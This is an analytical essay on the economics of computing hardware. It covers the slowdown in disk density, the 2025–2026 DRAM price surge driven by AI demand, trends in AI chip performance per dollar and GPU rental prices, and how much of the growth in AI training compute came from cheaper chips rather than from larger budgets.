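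The law had already failed when Naik wrote. In *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, Rosenthal (2026) dates the slowdown to about 2010 and puts growth since then at around 11 percent a year. Lauhoff and Shahidi put annual growth from 2012 to 2025 at 8.5 percent. At these rates, density doubled every 6.6 to 8.5 years, which is between Naik's slowdown and fast-doubling scenarios. If the old pace had continued, disks in 2025 would have held about 500 times as much per square inch as they did.

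Kryder's own forecasts illustrate how sudden the change was. In 2005 he expected disks to reach a trillion bits per square inch in about six years, but they took about eleven. In 2009 he projected that a small 40-terabyte drive would cost about $40 in 2020, or $1 a terabyte. The average price in 2025 was $15 a terabyte. Seagate has only recently begun shipping 40-terabyte drives, and they are full-size.

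The fall in disk prices slowed less than the growth in density. *Bits per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012), a post on Rosenthal's blog, attributed about three-quarters of the price fall over the previous two decades to density, and the rest to larger production runs, better manufacturing and thinner profit margins. It argued that the last three had gone into reverse and would contribute little in the medium term. That was too pessimistic, since density explains only 60 to 75 percent of the fall since 2012 in unadjusted dollars, depending on which growth rate one uses. Some of the remainder probably came from filling drives with helium, which let manufacturers fit more platters into the same case.

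Growth in hard-disk density slowed because ordinary heat can flip a very small magnetised spot. Engineers can use a material that is harder to magnetise, but then the write head can't magnetise it. In heat-assisted recording, a laser warms the spot just before the head writes to it, and the spot becomes stable as it cools. Kryder was describing this method in 2005, but Seagate didn't ship such drives in quantity until early 2025, 14 years after a laboratory demonstration.

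The new drives may speed up progress again. The highest density on sale rose 18 percent in a year, from about 1,800 gigabits per square inch in 2024 (Lauhoff, 2025) to about 2,130 in 2025. But one year's gain after a long-awaited change of technology doesn't establish a trend, and Rosenthal warns that Seagate's planned 100-terabyte drive may take longer than the company projects.

### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

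DRAM prices began to climb in the spring of 2025. Counterpoint Research put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369 percent more than a year earlier, on only about 4 percent more memory, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The implied change in price is:

price ratio = revenue ratio / shipment ratio = 4.69 / 1.04 = 4.5

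So the average gigabit cost 4.5 times as much as a year before. The 4 percent growth in shipments may be since the previous quarter only, but if shipments had grown 20 percent over the year, the price would still have been 3.9 times as high. Counterpoint's average for the quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, which implies about 42 cents a year earlier.

An average price can also change because customers buy different products. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI chip, used to cost far more per gigabit than ordinary DRAM. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary memory grew much faster. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM prices fell in the year to the second quarter.

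The average therefore probably understates the increase for ordinary memory. For example, if HBM made up a fifth of revenue a year earlier and its revenue then doubled, revenue from everything else rose 5.4-fold. The price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard type, similarly rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

A 4.5-fold price increase cancels 2.2 doublings, which took 9 to 12 years at the pace since 2010. Some prices have risen more. Notebookcheck reports that an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $25 in August 2026, 8.6 times its price in June 2016, or about six times after adjusting for inflation. This case is extreme because manufacturers are moving production away from older types of memory, and DDR4 has sometimes cost more than the newer DDR5.

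Flash and disk prices rose too. Laptop makers responded by putting smaller solid-state drives in mainstream models, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), and shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent.

TrendForce expects contract prices, which large customers negotiate with suppliers, to keep rising. For the fourth quarter of 2026, it forecasts increases of 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for flash. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two. Compounded, these forecasts imply that ordinary DRAM prices will be 19 to 51 percent higher at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026.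 Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027.

For the companies buying most of the AI hardware, memory has become one of the largest expenses. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while the total grows 98 percent and then another 50 percent. If total spending in 2025 was 100, these percentages give:

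| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Memory would absorb more than the whole increase in cloud companies' spending in 2027, and their spending on processors, buildings and everything else would fall by about 9 percent. The companies are unlikely to accept this for long without finding ways to use less memory. Still, the forecast shows that total spending has become a misleading measure of how much computing they are adding.

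### Why supply could not keep up

An AI model has to read its parameters from memory again for each new piece of text it generates, so memory speed often limits how fast the chip can work. HBM is fast because it stacks up to 16 DRAM chips and connects them to the processor through thousands of short wires. But it takes up to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as DDR5, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI*. At that ratio, a manufacturer that makes only DDR5 and moves 10 percent of its wafers to HBM would produce 7.5 percent fewer gigabytes in total.

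The Alliance describes an AI server with eight accelerators, 1.6 terabytes of HBM and about 3 terabytes of DDR5. If HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity per terabyte as DDR5, that server uses as much wafer capacity as about 9.4 terabytes of DDR5. An ordinary server built in 2025 has less than 1 terabyte of memory. AI agents also do much of their work on ordinary processors with ordinary memory, which helps explain why DDR5 prices rose more than HBM prices.

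Manufacturers can't respond quickly, because a new DRAM factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build and bring up to full output. They can get more from existing factories by moving to a newer process. Samsung's latest process yields about 70 percent more bits per wafer than its process from two generations earlier. Switching reduces output at first, while engineers install new equipment and reduce defects.

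There are also few companies left to expand. About 20 significant manufacturers made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but repeated slumps drove most of them out. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron now dominate. Figures in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* imply that Samsung and SK hynix together had about 68 percent of revenue at the end of 2025.

All three had recent reasons for caution. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* reports that the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock in early 2023. By December 2025 it had about three weeks of DRAM, according to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional*, which comes from an investment firm.

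### A cycle or a lasting change

Earlier DRAM shortages all ended in falling prices. In 1993 Windows PCs needed about four times as much memory as their predecessors, and prices rose sharply. Companies announced around 50 new chip factories in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60 percent. Smartphones and cloud computing caused another shortage in 2010, but by November the contract price of one common product had fallen 46 percent from its peak in the first half of that year. Patel and colleagues count further booms in 2017–2018 and during the pandemic. Booms usually peaked within one or two years, because high profits funded new capacity that arrived after demand had weakened.

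The current shortage fits this pattern in some ways. *The Chip Insider* calls it partly a "classic reversal" after the glut of 2023. Manufacturers also have high profits to fund expansion again. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM for the three leading manufacturers between 2026 and 2028. Chinese companies are building factories too, and most of their planned capacity should be ready within two years.

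But this boom is already unusually long. If TrendForce is right, prices will have risen for more than two and a half years by the end of 2027. In the same update, TechInsights argues that large customers are signing long-term supply agreements, which may dampen future swings, and that manufacturers' margins will settle above their old average. AI companies have also been much less sensitive to price than laptop buyers, though this will last only if AI investment keeps growing.

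Higher margins raise the price of memory once, after which it can fall as quickly as before, whereas a physical limit on the capacitor makes each later doubling take longer. There is strong evidence of such a slowdown from before the shortage: DRAM prices had been falling much more slowly since 2010, and chip capacity had been growing much more slowly since 2014. The two explanations are compatible, and the most likely one overall is an unusually severe cycle on top of a slow trend. Slow progress in density also makes shortages worse, because manufacturers have to meet a jump in demand mostly by building new factories.

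New designs could relieve some of the pressure. Ma and Patterson propose high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM stack, at a similar reading speed. It would suit a model's parameters, which don't change while the model is in use. But flash takes much longer to begin each read and wears out if written to too often, so an AI chip would still need some DRAM.

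### What DRAM would have to cost by 2030

The price of 42 cents per gigabit in the third quarter of 2025 is a reasonable starting point, although it was already above the 20 to 30 cents that Counterpoint considers normal for the preceding years. The table shows what DRAM would cost five years later, in constant dollars, if the shortage had ended by then and each trend had continued throughout.

| Doubling time from 2025 | Price per gigabit in 2030 | Fall from $1.90 |
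|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years (the long-run pace) | 4 cents | 98% |
| 5 years | 21 cents | 89% |
| 10 years | 30 cents | 84% |
| 25 years | 37 cents | 81% |
| No progress | 42 cents | 78% |

A price of 21 cents or less would mean that the shortage was only cyclical and that DRAM was back in the fast-doubling scenario. A price between 30 and 37 cents would mean that the shortage was over but that DRAM fit the slowdown scenario. A price well above 42 cents five years after the starting point would suggest a lasting change, especially if manufacturers had added a lot of capacity by then.

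Even the weakest recovery in the table would require a historic slump in prices. If the average price follows TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM until the end of 2027, it would then have to fall by about half every year to get back to 42 cents by the third quarter of 2030. Reaching 21 cents by then would take a fall of about 60 percent a year, roughly a repeat of the 1990s crash each year for almost three years. Either is possible if AI spending collapses just as the new factories open, but a price above 42 cents in 2030 looks more likely.

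A single year's price isn't enough to tell the slower trends apart, because the gap between 30 and 37 cents is much smaller than an ordinary swing in DRAM prices. An average over several years would be more reliable. Chip capacity would also help, because it doesn't depend on profit margins. If manufacturers sell 64-gigabit DRAM chips by 2030, capacity will have doubled about every five years since the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, compared with every eight years if the largest chips are still 32 gigabits.

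## AI chips since 2006

Arithmetic on AI chips has kept getting cheaper at close to the old pace of Moore's law, even as improvement in ordinary processors and memory slowed. Most of these chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which manufacturers designed to draw images for games. Every pixel on a screen needs much the same calculation, so a GPU has thousands of simple cores that work at once, while a CPU has a few complicated ones.

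Neural networks turned out to suit this hardware. Running them mostly involves multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and a chip can work out each entry of the result separately. By Amdahl's law, thousands of cores help only when almost none of the work has to happen in sequence, and little of the work in matrix multiplication does.

### What made the chips faster

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT, 2026) collects the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. The first, the C870, could do 0.35 trillion operations a second (0.35 teraflops). The B300, released in 2025, does 2,250 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, about 6,400 times as many.

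Some of that gain came from adding cores. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has up to 16,896. The full design has 18,432, but Nvidia disables some so it can sell chips with a few defects. Engineers can keep adding cores as long as they have room for more transistors. But a transistor costs only slightly less than it did at 28 nanometres, so extra cores are no longer almost free.

Units for matrix arithmetic helped more. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and it has to fetch new numbers each time. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in a single operation. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices, which takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, so it used each number four times. Less fetching leaves more of the chip's area and power for arithmetic. Later Tensor Cores handle larger blocks and so reuse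 each number more, but most of the benefit came from introducing these units, which designers can do only once.

Shorter numbers were the other big source of speed. AI models tolerate imprecise arithmetic, and a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers is smaller than one for 32-bit numbers, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, then for 8-bit, and for 4-bit in 2024. Little room remains for further gains. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and two more halvings would reduce it to a single bit, making chips at most four times faster. Each halving also loses some accuracy, and converting a model to shorter numbers takes extra work.

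Nvidia's best-known statistic about its own progress depends heavily on shorter numbers. In 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 teraflops on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 on the new Blackwell chips. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second for 4-bit numbers. The second also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed if at least half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in the right places. Without these two changes the gain is:

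20,000 / 19 / 4 / 2 = 132 times

That is still 84 percent a year, but it includes the arrival of Tensor Cores and a doubling of the silicon. A chipmaking machine can print only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's largest chips were already near the limit, at just over 800 square millimetres. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon of about that size, called dies, in one package, and it can join more. But two dies use twice the silicon, so they double the product's speed without much improving its performance per dollar.

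Stacked memory (HBM) arrived in 2016. The P100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, was 732 gigabytes a second, more than twice the 333 of the best model in the previous generation. HBM bandwidth has since grown 27 percent a year. HBM is also expensive, which greatly affects how much computing a dollar buys.

Finally, the chips use more power, 1,100 watts for the B300 against 171 for the C870. That accounts for only a 6.4-fold increase in performance, so the work done per watt rose about a thousandfold. Manufacturers can raise the power further if their customers can cool the machines and get enough electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue, mainly because they see shorter numbers and extra dies as short-term solutions.

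### How Epoch AI gets 49 percent a year

The estimate that Epoch AI published in 2026 covers 24 chips from six companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the total speed of the chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

A chip therefore counts in proportion to what customers spend on it, so a cheap chip that nobody buys has no effect. Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 100 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 200 on 4-bit numbers, scores 800 either way, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise the score.

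The 49 percent annual growth rate comes from a trend fitted to these quarterly figures, and corresponds to a doubling time of 1.7 years (90 percent interval 1.4 to 2.3). The growth came almost entirely from the switch to Blackwell chips. In the second quarter of 2024, 70 percent of spending still went to the H100 and the closely related H200. Their performance per dollar improved only because of inflation and a fall in price from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. By the end of 2025, 79 percent of spending went to two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, which offered 1.8 and 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100.

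With so few steps, the estimated growth rate depends on how one draws the trend line. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025, performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, a factor of 2.5 in two and three-quarter years. That is only 40 percent a year, or a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

A longer comparison supports the faster figure. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it does roughly 200 times the work:

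200 / 5.5 ≈ 36

Epoch AI's own figure is a 37-fold gain, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years. This compares only two chips, though, and the P100 was the last of Nvidia's top data-centre GPUs without Tensor Cores, so the gain includes the full benefit of adding them.

### Arithmetic and memory in the same chip

Epoch AI's measure leaves out memory. The MIT study tracks it separately from computing speed, and the two have developed very differently. The table gives growth per dollar from 2007 to 2025 for all GPUs with a known price and for the best GPU of each year. The 37 percent figure comes from dividing the growth in the best GPUs' speed by the growth in their price (1.687 / 1.227). The study doesn't adjust prices for inflation, so the last column adjusts them at 2.5 percent a year.

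| Per dollar | All GPUs | Best GPU of each year | Best GPU, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 41% a year, doubling in 2.0 years | 37%, 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Memory capacity | 9.0%, 8.0 years | 5.8%, 12.3 years | 8.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8%, 9.2 years | 5.6%, 12.7 years | 8.8 years |

Someone who bought Nvidia's best chip every year was therefore in the fast-doubling scenario for arithmetic and, before adjusting for inflation, in the slowdown scenario for memory. After adjusting for inflation, memory falls between the two scenarios, just outside the slowdown scenario. For the best GPUs, time explains less than half of the variation in either memory measure, compared with 93 percent for 16-bit arithmetic. But no reasonable adjustment brings memory anywhere near a doubling time of two years.

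The best GPUs do worse on memory per dollar than the rest because their prices rose faster, by 22.7 percent a year compared with 14.8 percent for all GPUs. Their memory still grew, from 1.5 gigabytes to 270.

The buyer's workload determines which of these rates matters. A B300 can do about 290 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time its memory delivers one byte, compared with fewer than five for the C870. When an AI model writes text for one user, the chip reads each two-byte parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the B300's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators avoid this by answering many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads for hundreds of replies. A company with enough simultaneous users therefore gets much of the benefit of the faster arithmetic, while one that wants the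 quickest possible reply for a single user sees speed improve at closer to the rate for bandwidth.

Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic have done worst. Nvidia's speed on 64-bit numbers peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because the company used the chip area for shorter formats. Nvidia's best chip also costs more than it did in 2022, so a dollar spent on it buys much less 64-bit arithmetic. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 on 64-bit numbers.

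### Why the estimates differ

In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72. It considered anything below 2 years implausible. Four years later it estimated 1.7 years. Progress may well have sped up, but the two studies also measured different things. The 2022 study used 32-bit arithmetic and gave every model equal weight, including gaming cards that no AI company would buy in quantity. For the 26 GPUs in that study that researchers had used to train notable AI models, the doubling time was 2.07 years.

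The number format alone can change the estimated doubling time by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's review of earlier work lists three estimates that Bergal made in 2019: 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that combines multiplication with addition. Epoch AI distrusted the 1.8-year estimate because it seemed to rest on only nine data points.

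Counting bits, as Epoch AI now does, doesn't completely solve the problem. The B300 does 14,000 teraflops at 4 bits and 4,500 at 8, a ratio of 3.1 when the usual ratio is two. Its score is therefore 56,000 at 4 bits but 36,000 at 8. On 16-bit numbers, it is no faster than the previous year's B200, and the MIT data imply prices of about $55,000 for the B300 and $45,000 for the B200. A customer who uses 16-bit arithmetic therefore got 18 percent less performance per dollar from the newer chip. In Epoch AI's data, however, the GB300, which uses the same generation of GPU as the B300, offers 32 percent more per dollar than the GB200.

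Studies also differ in how they treat Tensor Cores. Epoch AI's earlier hardware studies put them in a separate trend from ordinary cores and found growth of 30 percent a year in 16-bit performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both in one trend and found 41 percent. They argue that the two kinds of core compete for the same space on the chip. A single trend is the right choice for an AI company, which uses whichever core is faster, but the 41 percent includes a one-time jump from the introduction of Tensor Cores.

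Prices are harder to establish than speeds. Nvidia rarely publishes a price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. The MIT team left about a third of its GPUs out of the per-dollar results because it had no prices for them. Epoch AI uses reported transactions, assigns each chip one representative price, and counts only the chip and its board rather than the whole server.

The seller's profit margin also affects these scores. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, a chip built for AI, scores 5.9, compared with 1 for Nvidia's H100 and 2.3 for its GB300. Google designs TPUs mainly for its own use, so Epoch AI prices them at what Google pays its suppliers, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. Nvidia had $61 billion of revenue in the year to January 2024 and spent $17 billion making what it sold, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus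 Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023). If the GB300 had the same margin, pricing it at cost would raise its score to 8.3, well above the TPU's. The TPU's apparent lead may therefore come entirely from the difference in how the two chips are priced.

Because the average for the whole market is weighted by spending, it can rise even when no chip improves. If buyers moved a tenth of their spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, it would rise by about 15 percent. A shift of this kind may be under way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of TPUs grew by about 65 percent in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips.

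All these studies use peak speed, which real programs seldom reach. Epoch AI found that over the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the peak 8-bit capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier, because of better software and better-balanced machines. For this kind of work, performance per dollar improved faster than peak speed per dollar.

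### Is the long-run trend faster than exponential?

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth* makes the case that all such estimates are too low. It starts from a chart of computing per dollar since 1900 that Kurzweil had published, and adds a point for 2023, a $270 AMD gaming card that does 21.4 teraflops. On the chart's logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would be a straight line, but the points curve upward. The post therefore fits a curve of the general form:

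ln(price-performance) = *a* + *b* × e^(*ct*)

On this curve, the growth rate grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. By 2023, the curve implied a doubling time of 0.93 years. Extended to 2030, it gives a gain of about 1,000 times, compared with about 10 times for an ordinary exponential.

According to the post, the difference arises because a study of 10 or 15 years covers only one technology, such as the GPU. Any one technology eventually levels off, but Kurzweil expected another to replace it each time. This explanation is reasonable and fits the shortening doubling times that Nagy and Farmer found.

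The fit is weak, however. The post's author drew it by eye to match the curve on Kurzweil's chart, and wrote that the 1,000 was approximate. A table added later mixes number formats. It lists one Nvidia gaming card at 83 teraflops for 8-bit arithmetic, but a commenter pointed out that this is the card's speed on ordinary 16- and 32-bit work. The card reaches 661 teraflops at 8 bits with its Tensor Cores. Kurzweil's chart shows that progress sped up during the 20th century, but it can't show that a new technology will arrive in time to keep it speeding up.

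More recent data suggest that progress is slowing instead. One commenter, a former chip designer, used a list of the cheapest computing available in each year. A hundredfold improvement took 6 years up to 2003, 9 years up to 2012 and 11 years up to 2023. The doubling time therefore rose from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years, whereas it should have fallen according to the super-exponential curve.

Progress since the post has fallen well short of the curve. A doubling time of 0.93 years would have multiplied performance per dollar nearly eightfold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, but in Epoch AI's data it rose 2.5-fold. That figure is an average of what people bought, while the post was about the best value on sale, which has also fallen behind the curve. Counted in bits, the AMD card of 2023 did about 2.5 trillion operations per second per dollar, and the TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's data,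 does 3.6 trillion.

By the same count, a $270 gaming card offers almost twice as much peak arithmetic per dollar as a GB300. AI companies still buy the GB300 because large models also need a lot of fast memory and fast connections between chips.

### What the chips cost in 2026

The rents in the table are the median prices that cloud companies advertised in November 2026, from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026). Reserved rents are for customers who commit to a longer period. The H100's purchase price is Epoch AI's figure for 2025, and the B300's is from the MIT study. The other two purchase prices are ranges that the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) took from a buyers' guide.

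| Chip | Purchase price | Rent per hour | Reserved rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $26,000 | $3.92 | $3.26 |
| H200 | $30,000–55,000 | $4.61 | |
| B200 | $30,000–50,000 | $7.99 | |
| B300 | about $55,000 | $9.32 | $5.02 |

At advertised hourly rents, three years of progress have not increased the amount of 16-bit arithmetic a customer gets per dollar. A B300 does 2.3 times as much as an H100 but costs 2.4 times as much to rent. Customers who reserve a B300 get about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar as they would with an H100. Customers who can use 4-bit numbers also gain, since the H100 has no hardware for them.

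Advertised prices overstate what people pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the two in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. Both kinds of data show a clear direction in rents, though. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of an hour on an H100 fell 58 percent, from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, as one would expect when newer chips arrive. The index then stayed near $2.80 until March 2026, by which time SemiAnalysis was listing short-term capacity as sold out.

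The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). If new chips offer 49 percent more computing per dollar each year, owners of old chips should have to cut their rents by a third every year to compete, which would have brought $1.70 down to $1.14 by October 2026. Instead, H100 rents on the trading platform Ornn rose 22 percent in one month, to $3.28 in September, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. At $2.74 an hour, a year of continuous use brings in $24,000, nearly the full purchase price of an H100, which came out in 2022.

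Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. By late November, the market price was an estimated $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A renter's dollar therefore bought less computing at the end of 2026 than a year before, a worse outcome than any in Naik's slowdown scenario.

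The cause is scarcity rather than a lack of technical progress. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips went back to older ones. The memory shortage made this worse because server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. SemiAnalysis found that some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres. Rents could fall quickly once supply catches up, but probably not in early 2027. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) collects press reports that Nvidia has told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15 percent on servers shipping then, again because of memory.

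### Rubin and Rubin Ultra

Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August 2026. It expected to sell $20 billion of Rubin systems in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Its main product is a rack, a cabinet of 72 GPUs that work as one machine.

The most detailed cost estimate comes from a June report by the research firm Bernstein, summarised in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein put a Rubin GPU at about $55,000, the same as a B300. But it counted the HBM separately, at $1.09 million a rack, or about $15,000 per GPU, because it expected the price of the newest HBM to rise from $16.60 a gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. Together, the chip and memory cost about $70,000.

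Each Rubin GPU has about 286 gigabytes of memory, little more than the B300's 270, so at those prices memory per dollar falls by about a sixth. A Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell rack on 8-bit numbers, so arithmetic per dollar rises about 2.7-fold. The divergence that the MIT team found over 18 years has widened with this generation.

Arithmetic per dollar improves less for the whole rack. Bernstein's total is $9.1 million, including ordinary memory, storage and networking. Other analysts put it at $6 million to $9 million, against about $4 million for a rack of the latest Blackwell chips, according to MPAK (2026), in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*. A Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast at 1.5 to 2.3 times the price, so it does 1.5 to 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. It arrived a little over a year after the chips it replaces. Epoch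 AI's trend of 49 percent a year would give about 1.65 times as much in that period, so Rubin is roughly on trend even at Bernstein's high price.

Nvidia's own figures are far higher. In July it claimed ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that AI models read and write) per megawatt for Rubin as for the first Blackwell racks, at a tenth of the cost, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*. A month later, Koparkar (2026) raised this on Nvidia's blog, in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, to as much as 30 times the work per megawatt and a 35th of the cost, even though the post compared Rubin with the newer and better GB300. The difference seems to come mostly from the workload. The second test used AI agents that write code, which have to reread everything they have done so far at each step, and Rubin handles such long inputs especially well.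 Real gains could plausibly exceed the 3.5-fold increase in peak speed, because Epoch AI found large improvements in agents' use of existing chips. But Nvidia chose the task, and a 30-fold gain on its best case doesn't show how large the average gain is.

Nvidia quotes work per megawatt because many data centres can't get more electricity, not because electricity is a large part of the cost. By Bernstein's estimate, power for a one-gigawatt data centre full of Rubin racks would cost about $1.3 billion a year, even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Building and equipping the data centre costs $7.9 billion a year when spread over six years. If power were plentiful, the price of the hardware would matter much more than its efficiency.

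The next product, Rubin Ultra, will cost even more. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, reports an estimate 2.3 times as high as Bernstein's for a Rubin rack. At that price, a Rubin Ultra rack would need to be 2.3 times as fast as a Rubin rack to match its performance per dollar. If it arrives a year after Rubin, it would need to be 3.4 times as fast to keep performance per dollar growing at 49 percent a year.

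## AI training since 2020: cheaper hardware against more spending

Since 2020, cheaper chips have accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in computing used to train AI models. Most of the rest came from developers spending more.

To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its parameters to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. At the 49 percent a year measured for AI chips, performance per dollar would have grown only about tenfold in that time.

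### How much of the growth came from chips

Training compute equals the money spent on training multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys, so the two growth factors multiply as well. In its November 2026 figures, Epoch AI has training costs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the measured factor of 5. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Chips account for ln 1.49 / ln 5.2, or 24 percent, and spending for 76 percent.

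The close match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods. The training compute figure starts in 2020 and the chip figure in 2023, and Epoch AI gives no period for training costs. In an older Epoch AI estimate, based on models from 2016 onwards, spending grew by a factor of only 2.4 a year. Epoch AI also estimated that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018. Dividing 4.2 by 2.4 leaves a factor of about 1.7 a year for cheaper operations, which is almost two-fifths of the growth. Chips probably contributed more in those years, when Tensor Cores and shorter number formats were new.

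A quarter may also be too high. The 49 percent covers only the chips, which account for about half of training spending. If the rest of the hardware got cheaper more slowly, hardware as a whole contributed less. And a company that rented its chips got less computing per dollar at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, so any growth in its computing that year had to come from a bigger budget.

The growth can also be divided among faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI found that since 2018 chip speed has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training runs by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips accounted for 27 percent of the growth, additional chips for 41 percent and longer runs for the remaining third, without taking into account what the chips cost.

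Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but this growth is about to end. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks being out of date before it finishes. Epoch AI puts the useful limit at about nine months and expects the leading models to reach it around 2027. If training times stopped growing, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers bought extra chips to compensate.

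### Two cases over five years

The table compares a continuation of the trends in AI chips and training budgets with two alternatives. In the first, chips slow down as Naik feared and their price-performance grows by only 4 percent a year. It would then double about every 18 years, which is well inside the slowdown scenario. In the second, chips stay on trend but training budgets stop growing.

| | Spending after 5 years | Performance per dollar | Training compute | Compared with trend | Time to reach the trend's 5-year level |
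|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on trend | 525 times | 7.3 times | 3,900 times | | 5 years |
| Chips slow to 4% a year | 525 times | 1.2 times | 640 times | 6 times lower | 6.4 years |
| Spending stays flat | no change | 7.3 times | 7.3 times | about 500 times lower | 21 years |

A hardware slowdown on its own would set developers back by about 17 months. Flat budgets would set them back by almost 16 years.

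But a 525-fold increase in spending is a large assumption. Epoch AI estimated that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a training run costs $300 million, that increase would bring the cost to about $158 billion five years later.

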